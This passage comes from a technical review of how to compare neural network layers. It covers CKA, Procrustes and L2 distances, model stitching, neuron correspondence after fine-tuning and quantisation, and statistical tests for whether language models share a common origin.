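| Output difference | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.04 / 0.18 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Label randomisation | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.45 / 0.70 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
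| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.72 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other three are areas under a precision-recall curve, which reach 1 when every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. With five models per group, chance level is about 0.44 for two groups and 0.17 for five groups.

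No measure ranked first for language, vision and graphs alike. Across all datasets and architectures, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision, and measures based on nearest neighbours also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance always ranked in the top half. For predicting output differences, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for vision and distance correlation for language. Distance correlation is related to CKA but uses distances between inputs instead of dot products.

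One-to-one matching did worse than Procrustes distance in most rows. This is expected given the evidence on recurring neurons, because most of these networks had independent starts.

The benchmark also shows how much preprocessing matters. It includes two versions of Procrustes distance, which differ only in whether the layers are divided by their Frobenius norms. Omitting this step raised the score for separating BERT models by label randomisation from 0.49 to 0.86, so the overall size of the activations must have helped to identify models that had memorised random labels. For GraphSAGE, a graph network, omitting it lowered the correlation with output differences from 0.63 to −0.18, so the size of the activations was a distraction in that case.

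The results for accuracy difference are the hardest to interpret because the protocol uses about ten models per dataset, which differ only in their seeds and so tend to have similar accuracies. Klabunde and colleagues add that a difference in outputs may come from the final classifier rather than from the layer before it. In the tests by design, they checked that the models behaved as intended, but they could not fully control what the models learned.

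### Agreement with the behaviour of vision models

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared networks by their answers to individual images, because accuracy is a crude summary of behaviour. They used 19 vision models, including convolutional networks, transformers and untrained versions of four architectures. For each of 20 image datasets, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, mostly from the layer before the output. They then measured whether two models gave similar probabilities, confused the same classes and failed on the same images.

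For each dataset, they calculated the correlation between the models' similarity in activations and their similarity in behaviour:

| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Representational similarity analysis resembles CKA but compares the rank order of the similarities between inputs. Linear predictivity measures how well a regression on one model's activations predicts the other's. It did poorly because regression is so flexible that it can predict an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's. Neuroscientists often use it to compare models with brains, but a high score may be weak evidence that the two do the same thing.

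Bo and colleagues also measured how clearly each method separated groups of models, using d′, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained models with a mean d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Soft matching was best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61. The behavioural measures hardly distinguished these architectures, with a d′ of at most 0.61. Soft matching therefore detects a real difference between the networks that has little effect on their answers.

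The high correlations for Procrustes distance and CKA may be due in large part to the untrained models. These behave very differently from trained ones, so a measure can score well simply by separating the two groups. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they examined coarse distinctions rather than small changes, such as a new seed. Procrustes distance could therefore succeed here and still fail on corrupted images, where all the networks were trained in the same way.

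### Model stitching

Another approach is to connect two networks and see whether the combination works. *Model stitching* takes the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, freezes both, and joins them with a simple map, usually a linear one plus a constant. If the stitched network is nearly as accurate as the second network was on its own, researchers often conclude that the two layers are similar. The result depends on how one chooses the map. Balogh and Jelasity compared two methods:

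- *Task-loss matching* trains the map to make the stitched network's answers correct.
- *Direct matching* ignores the answers and finds the map T that minimises ‖T(A) − B‖, where A holds the first network's activations and B holds the activations that the second network's later layers normally receive.

Direct matching produces two scores: the accuracy of the stitched network and the L2 distance that remains after fitting the map.

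Balogh and Jelasity tried both methods on the layer test described above and on an easier version within a single network. In the easier version, each layer should be most similar to itself, because a map that changes nothing gives a perfect match.

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, vision transformer | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
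| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, L2 distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Task-loss matching often failed even the easier test. In one ResNet-18, the output of the last block could replace the output of the first with no loss of accuracy, although the two blocks do very different things. Replacing the last block's output with the first's kept only 40% of the accuracy.

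A likely reason is that the last block has already separated the classes, so the map only has to turn each class into some pattern that the later layers will classify correctly, even one they would never normally receive. To test this, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise unusual activations at each layer. When the last block replaced the first, the detector distinguished the stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly.

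High accuracy after task-loss matching therefore shows that the first network's layer contains enough information for the task and that the second network can be made to use it, but not that the two layers represent inputs similarly. This weakens earlier claims that all successful networks learn similar representations, to the extent that they rely on this kind of stitching. Direct matching avoids the problem because the map has to reproduce the second network's activations.

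### Similar outputs from dissimilar layers

Tests based on behaviour assume that a good measure should rate networks as similar when their outputs are similar. The NeurIPS 2025 paper by Nielsen and colleagues, discussed in the section on CCA, shows that this assumption need not hold, because models with very close but not identical probabilities can have very different last hidden layers.

The formula from that section helps to explain this. The activations determine differences between *logarithms* of probabilities, whereas the usual measures of similarity between outputs depend mostly on the probabilities themselves. Suppose one model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.000001, with the right answer taking the rest. The outputs are practically the same, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference, is only about 0.0004. But the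 logarithms differ by 4.6, so the activations or the output weights have to differ considerably. With thousands of possible answers, many such differences can occur.

A measure that gives a low similarity to two models with nearly identical outputs may therefore be right. A poor correlation with behaviour is better evidence against a measure when the measure gives a high similarity to models that behave very differently. Bo and colleagues similarly want to avoid measures that falsely indicate internal similarity, but don't expect a measure to reproduce behavioural similarity exactly, since large networks can compute similar answers in different ways.

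### No test of an unmatched distance

None of these studies tested an unmatched Lp distance. The closest measures they tested were Procrustes distance, one-to-one matching and the L2 distance after direct matching, all of which first align the layers.

After centring and dividing by the norms, the L2 distance between networks trained from independent initialisations, without matching their neurons, would probably be near 1.41 for most pairs of layers, whatever their depth. It would therefore find the corresponding layer about as often as guessing. It also cannot compare layers of different widths, which rules it out for most pairs of the vision models that Bo and colleagues compared.

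In the deletion test, one can work out the result exactly. Deleting a layer's weakest components doesn't rotate the remaining ones, so if the reduced layer keeps the original neurons as its coordinates, no rotation brings it closer to the original. The unmatched L2 distance then equals the Procrustes distance:

d² = 2 − 2√(share of variance kept).

If half the variance remains after the deletion, unmatched L2 and Procrustes distance are both 0.77. But the threshold for detection is the distance between models with different seeds, which would be about 1.41 without matching. The deletion would reach this only when almost no variance was left. Unmatched L2 would therefore be as sensitive to the deletion as Procrustes distance, but would fail the test because it is also too sensitive to the choice of seed.

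The omission of Lp distances matters more for models that started from the same weights, which several of the studies include. The 100 BERT models in the HANS test came from one pretrained model. In *ReSi*, the ALBERT models also came from a single pretrained model, as did the SmolLM2 models, and the vision transformers started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Subtracting these models' activations neuron by neuron is meaningful, but nobody reported whether the resulting distances track behaviour.

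Unmatched L2 distance could do better or worse than Procrustes distance on the HANS test, because it is never smaller and the excess could be useful or misleading. If fine-tuning rotates a layer without affecting what the network does, Procrustes distance correctly ignores the rotation, while unmatched L2 includes it and adds noise. If the later layers stay almost the same, the rotation changes what they compute, and Procrustes distance misses a difference that matters. The code for the HANS test and all 100 models are public, so adding unmatched L2 to the comparison would take little work.

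## Models whose neurons already correspond: fine-tuned, compressed and earlier versions

When two models derive from the same weights, one can subtract their activations without matching neurons first. Examples are a model before and after fine-tuning, two checkpoints of one training run, and a model and its quantised version, which stores the same weights with fewer bits. Invariant measures such as CKA also work on these pairs, but they ignore some changes that matter when the neurons already correspond.

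### Why training keeps neurons in order

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rely on a simple property of training. Let π reorder a network's hidden neurons, with the neighbouring weights adjusted to match. Let T be a complete training run with fixed data and batch order. For common optimisers such as Adam and any starting weights θ,

T(π(θ)) = π(T(θ)).

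Reordering the neurons and then training gives the same network as training and then reordering, because a neuron's updates depend on its gradients and not on its index. This is no longer true if the learning rate depends on the index, or if training switches off neurons according to a fixed list.

Standard random initialisation is equally likely to produce any ordering of the same neurons, so training cannot make neurons with the same index correspond across independently initialised networks, however long it lasts. Networks that start from the same weights begin with matching indices, and the optimiser never moves a neuron to another index, although the neuron can gradually come to respond to something else.

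CKA discards the correspondence between neurons. Suppose fine-tuning turns layer A of the worked example into its rotated copy, while the next layer stays the same and classifies a photograph as "day" whenever the second neuron is positive. In A, this rule is right for all four photographs. In the rotated copy, the second neuron is negative for both cats and positive for both dogs, so the rule is right for only two. CKA and CCA still equal 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, but the L2 distance is 77% of A's norm.

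L2 misleads in the opposite case, when fine-tuning also adjusts the next layer to undo the rotation.

### How long the correspondence lasts

In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence that neurons keep their places during training. They trained two VGG-16 image networks independently on CIFAR-10 and found a permutation that matched their neurons at the end of training. They then applied this same permutation to every earlier pair of checkpoints and measured the error barrier, which is the extra error from mixing the two networks' weights. The barrier was 3% to 8% throughout training, compared with about 70% between the finished networks without matching.

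If neurons had swapped roles during training, the final permutation would have failed on earlier checkpoints, unless the same swaps had happened in both networks. The earliest checkpoints are weak evidence, though, because mixing networks that still perform near chance can't lower their accuracy much.

The correspondence also held after pruning. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and retrained. The permutation found for the original networks aligned the pruned networks better than a new one found by weight matching on the pruned networks. Once reordered, one network's pattern of removed weights also worked in the other, with no loss of accuracy until only about 7% of the weights remained.

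Yet networks with a shared start can learn different things. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the weights of one of two identical networks, then trained both on the same batches. In a ResNet-20 at the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to cause a large barrier between the finished networks. Small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights caused any barrier.

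Matching neurons did not lower these barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions rather than having the same neurons in a different order. A better matching algorithm might find a correspondence that this one missed. The researchers left out the L2 distance between weights after matching, because matching generally reduces it only slightly. They also compared the last block's activations using CKA converted to an angle. Larger angles went with higher barriers, but the angle was above zero even for pairs with no barrier.

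A shared random initialisation is therefore a weaker guarantee than a shared pretrained model. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but longer pretraining did not always improve stability. They fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers.

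Their L2 distances are between weights, not activations. These distances rose with the barriers in the ResNets trained from scratch, but correlated little or not at all with the barriers in fine-tuned language models. A small distance between weights is thus weak evidence that two fine-tuned language models have stayed similar in other respects.

### Detecting a shared start

Zhu and colleagues use neuron order to test whether two language models are related. For each feed-forward layer, the test has three steps:

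1. Match the two models' neurons by the cosine similarity of their weights or activations.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between each neuron's index and its partner's index.
3. Convert the correlation into a p-value, and combine the p-values from all layers.

When two models are related, neuron 5 in one tends to match neuron 5 in the other, whereas the matching neuron in an unrelated model has a random index. The table shows p-values for comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

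| Model | Related to Llama 2? | Matching by weights | Matching by activations | L2 between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | no | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | no | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Amber | no | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | no | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5, Code Llama, Llemma, Orca 2 | yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.01 |

Across 21 models with this architecture, Zhu and colleagues correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, which was Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. As a control, they trained two OLMo 7B models from different initial weights, on the same data in a different order. At four checkpoints, the p-values from both kinds of matching ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so similar training alone did not produce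 a positive result.

The tiny p-values show that the order of the neurons has at least partly survived, but they don't measure how closely each neuron still resembles its counterpart. These layers have about 11,000 neurons each, so a rank correlation of just 0.1 in all 32 layers would give an equally extreme result.

L2 distance is more informative when compared with a baseline from shuffled neurons, as in the last column of the table. Earlier researchers had found that related models' weights are sometimes further apart than those of unrelated models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* instead compares each distance with 99 distances measured after randomly shuffling one model's neurons. For the related models, the original order gave a smaller distance than any shuffle, so the p-value was 0.01, the lowest that 99 shuffles allow. The same baseline works for activations, and the formula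 for the average over all orderings gives its mean without shuffling.

Reordering the neurons after training defeats this test without changing what the model does. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test for feed-forward layers that multiply two branches together. It matches the neurons separately in each branch and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling the neurons reorders both branches in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether the matchings agree.

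Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which shrank the feed-forward layers from 14,336 neurons to 8,192. The second test also showed that the neurons kept in the first layer came from all over the original list rather than from its beginning. Neuron 5 in the small model is thus probably not neuron 5 in the large one. Subtracting one layer from the other therefore requires the list of neurons that Meta kept.

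### Layer-by-layer shifts after fine-tuning

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, report L2 and CKA side by side. They taught Qwen3-4B the same updates to cancer guidelines through four kinds of question. One kind, extended matching, has several cases that share one pool of possible answers. The table gives each version's L2 distance from the original model as a ratio, its CKA with the original, and its accuracy at determining cancer stage.

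| Question format | Mean L2 ratio | Final-layer L2 ratio | Mean CKA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended matching | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.9943 | 64.8% |
| Fill in the blank | 0.047 | 0.114 | 0.9932 | 61.5% |
| Multiple select | 0.049 | 0.111 | 0.9914 | 61.7% |
| Short answer | 0.055 | 0.127 | 0.9902 | 62.7% |

The two averages rank the formats in the same order. Converting the nearly equal CKA scores to distances with √(2 − 2·CKA) gives about 0.11 to 0.14, a proportional spread similar to that of L2. In the final layer, L2 reverses the order of the two middle formats.

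The size of the shift did not predict accuracy, which was 57.6% before fine-tuning. The most accurate version shifted least, but among the other three, accuracy increased with the shift. Huang and colleagues suggest that extended matching teaches the updates with less unnecessary change. They describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal, and four versions are too few to establish their explanation.

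There is a mathematical reason for L2 and CKA to agree when shifts are small. For centred layers, let ε be the L2 distance divided by the original layer's norm, and R the original layer's participation ratio, its effective number of directions. Then

CKA ≥ √(1 − δ²), with δ = 2εR^(1/4) + ε²R^(1/2),

provided that δ is below 1. With ε = 0.05 and R = 100, CKA must be at least 0.94. A sufficiently small L2 distance therefore guarantees a high CKA, but a high CKA doesn't guarantee a small L2 distance, because of rotations.

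Other studies also find the largest shifts in late layers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. The cosine similarity of their mean activations was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and fell to between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. If the mean activations have equal norms, these values correspond to relative L2 distances below 0.045 in layers 1 to 15 and between 0.35 and 0.41 in the last layer. The early values may overstate the similarity, since averaging preserves constant offsets, which can keep the cosine high.

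Models that share a starting point can still diverge in their late layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that CKA between the original and fine-tuned models changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports a more extreme case in models fine-tuned separately for different languages. At layer 36, CKA between these models was often above 0.95 on the source side of the translation but in some cases below 0.20 on the target side.

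The residual stream carries forward changes from all the earlier blocks, so small changes can add up to a large shift in a late layer, even if fine-tuning didn't change that layer's weights most. To isolate one block's contribution, one can give both versions of the block the same input and compare what they add to the stream.

### Whether a shift predicts a change in behaviour

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment, question answering and translation. The researchers fine-tuned each model on clean data and on data with wrong labels, typos or grammatical errors. They then compared the clean and noisy versions layer by layer, using cosine similarity and CKA.

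Wrong labels generally caused the largest shifts and the most damage to performance. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, while typing errors at the same rate left it at 94.2%. Cosine similarity and CKA showed consistent patterns across layers. Rotation doesn't change CKA, so rotation alone cannot explain these shifts, because CKA fell too.

The link with behaviour was weaker for individual inputs. Activations usually moved further for inputs whose predictions changed, but they also moved for inputs whose predictions stayed the same.

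*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compares versions of Llama-3-8B trained further on text augmented for different parts of speech. Versions whose final layer diverged more from the original, as measured by CKA, tended to have lower training loss but predict held-out text less well, so the size of the divergence alone cannot show whether training helped. Both relationships were modest, with rank correlations of 0.38 and 0.35 in absolute value, so divergence explains only about 14% and 12% of the variation in ranks.

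### Rounding errors that barely affect CKA

Quantisation leaves the neurons in place and changes each weight slightly. As a simple model of its effect, suppose it adds independent errors of equal typical size to all D neurons, with a total L2 norm of ε times the layer's norm. With many inputs,

CKA ≈ 1 − ε²R/D.

For ε = 0.1, R = 100 and D = 4,096, CKA is about 0.9998, while the relative L2 distance is 0.1, matching the 10% error. CKA stays near 1 because most of the error lies in directions where the layer has little variance. Real rounding errors are less evenly spread, but the calculation shows why a CKA near 1 is poor evidence that compression was accurate.

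The L2 distance is more useful here because it limits how far the outputs can move when the later layers are unchanged. One can check whether the error matters by inserting the quantised layer's activations into the original model and measuring the change in its outputs.

### Training a student to match a teacher's activations

L2 can also serve as a training objective. In distillation, a network called the student learns to imitate another, usually larger, network called the teacher. Besides matching the teacher's outputs, the student can learn to match its activations at a chosen layer by minimising

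‖SM − T‖² / (N·D_T).

S and T are the student's and teacher's activation matrices for the same N inputs, with D_S and D_T neurons. M is a learned D_S × D_T matrix that converts the student's activations to the teacher's width. Training adjusts the student and M together but keeps the teacher fixed.

If the student has the same width as the teacher and starts from the teacher's weights, the learned map M is unnecessary. The loss is then the mean squared entrywise difference, which trains each student neuron to match the corresponding teacher neuron. This is useful if the student also keeps the teacher's later layers, because their weights depend on those coordinates. With a learned map, the student can use any coordinates from which a linear map recovers the teacher's activations. Balogh and Jelasity's direct matching for stitching minimises the same kind of distance, but with both networks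 frozen.

A narrow student cannot reproduce all of its teacher's activations. If the teacher is layer A and the student has only one neuron, the best neuron is a multiple of h1, the cat-or-dog signal. If the neuron equals h1, M is (3, 0) and the remaining error is h2, which accounts for 10% of A's squared norm. The student loses the day-or-night signal even if the task requires it. Massive activations can also dominate the loss unless one rescales or excludes them.

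An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that matching a layer's outputs can also recreate its hidden neurons. They replaced one feed-forward layer at a time in Vicuna 7B v1.5, a fine-tuned Llama 2, with a randomly initialised layer that had twice as many neurons. They trained each new layer to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs, using mean squared error. The two-branch test still detected the relationship to Llama 2 in all 32 layers, so the new neurons must have resembled the old ones to some degree, though not necessarily in the same order.

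### Comparing outputs

Direct subtraction works even for the outputs of independently initialised classifiers, because their columns list the classes in the same order. Suppose one classifier gives both cats a 90% probability of being cats and both dogs a 90% probability of being dogs, while a second does the reverse. Swapping the second classifier's columns makes the two matrices identical, so the one-to-one matching distance is 0 and CKA is 1. But direct subtraction gives an absolute difference of 0.8 in every entry, reflecting the classifiers' disagreement about every photograph.

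For a single input, half the L1 distance between the two models' output probabilities is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers, here 0.8. The share of inputs on which the models choose different answers is easier to interpret but doesn't measure changes in confidence.

Logits are the scores that a softmax converts into probabilities. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits doesn't change its probabilities, so one should subtract the mean of each input's logits before computing an L2 distance. If the L∞ distance between an input's old and new logits is at most δ, no logit has changed by more than δ. The model's answer then stays the same if the highest logit originally led the second highest by more than 2δ.

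Each output column of a language model stands for a token, so one model's outputs can be subtracted from another's only if the two share a vocabulary. Even then, similar outputs are not evidence that the models started from the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared models' outputs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They found that Code Llama, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2, was further from it than LLaMA 7B and Amber were, although those two were trained independently. Fine-tuning had substantially changed Code Llama's predictions, but its neurons had kept the order they had in Llama 2.

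### Reading the numbers for one layer

For two centred activation matrices, let r = ‖B‖/‖A‖ be the norm ratio and c their cosine similarity. The relative L2 distance is then

‖A − B‖/‖A‖ = √(1 + r² − 2rc).

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a pretrained model twice on the same data with different seeds, and a third time on altered data. With invented numbers, the table compares one layer of the second and third models with the same layer of the first.

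| Compared with the first model | Norm ratio | Cosine | Relative L2 | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, different seed | 1.01 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.998 |
| Altered data | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.997 |

Changing the data moved the layer about 3.4 times as far as changing the seed did. The squared relative distance is 0.12, and the difference in norms contributes only (1.10 − 1)² = 0.01 of that, so most of the shift is in the pattern of the activations rather than their size. Shuffling the neurons would typically give a relative distance of about 1.5, so the neurons still correspond well.

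CKA is hardly different for the altered data and the new seed. Either the layer has mostly rotated, or the change is spread over many weak directions, like the rounding errors above. The Procrustes distance can separate these cases, because aligning the layers reduces the relative distance to about 0.10, the part due to size, if the change is a rotation with some rescaling, but leaves it much larger if the change is spread over weak directions.

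To see whether the shift matters, the researcher can insert the third model's activations into the first model at this layer and run the first model's later layers on them. If this disrupts the outputs, but the third model on its own gives the same answers as the first, then the third model's later layers must have adapted to the new coordinates.

A single pair of seeds gives a weak baseline, and more seeds would show how much the distance varies between them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* includes a comparison of this kind for CKA. The seeds also need checking, because changing the seed can affect the model's behaviour. In the HANS test, changing only the fine-tuning seed could change accuracy greatly. If the baseline includes differences like these, a shift no larger than the baseline may still change the model's behaviour.
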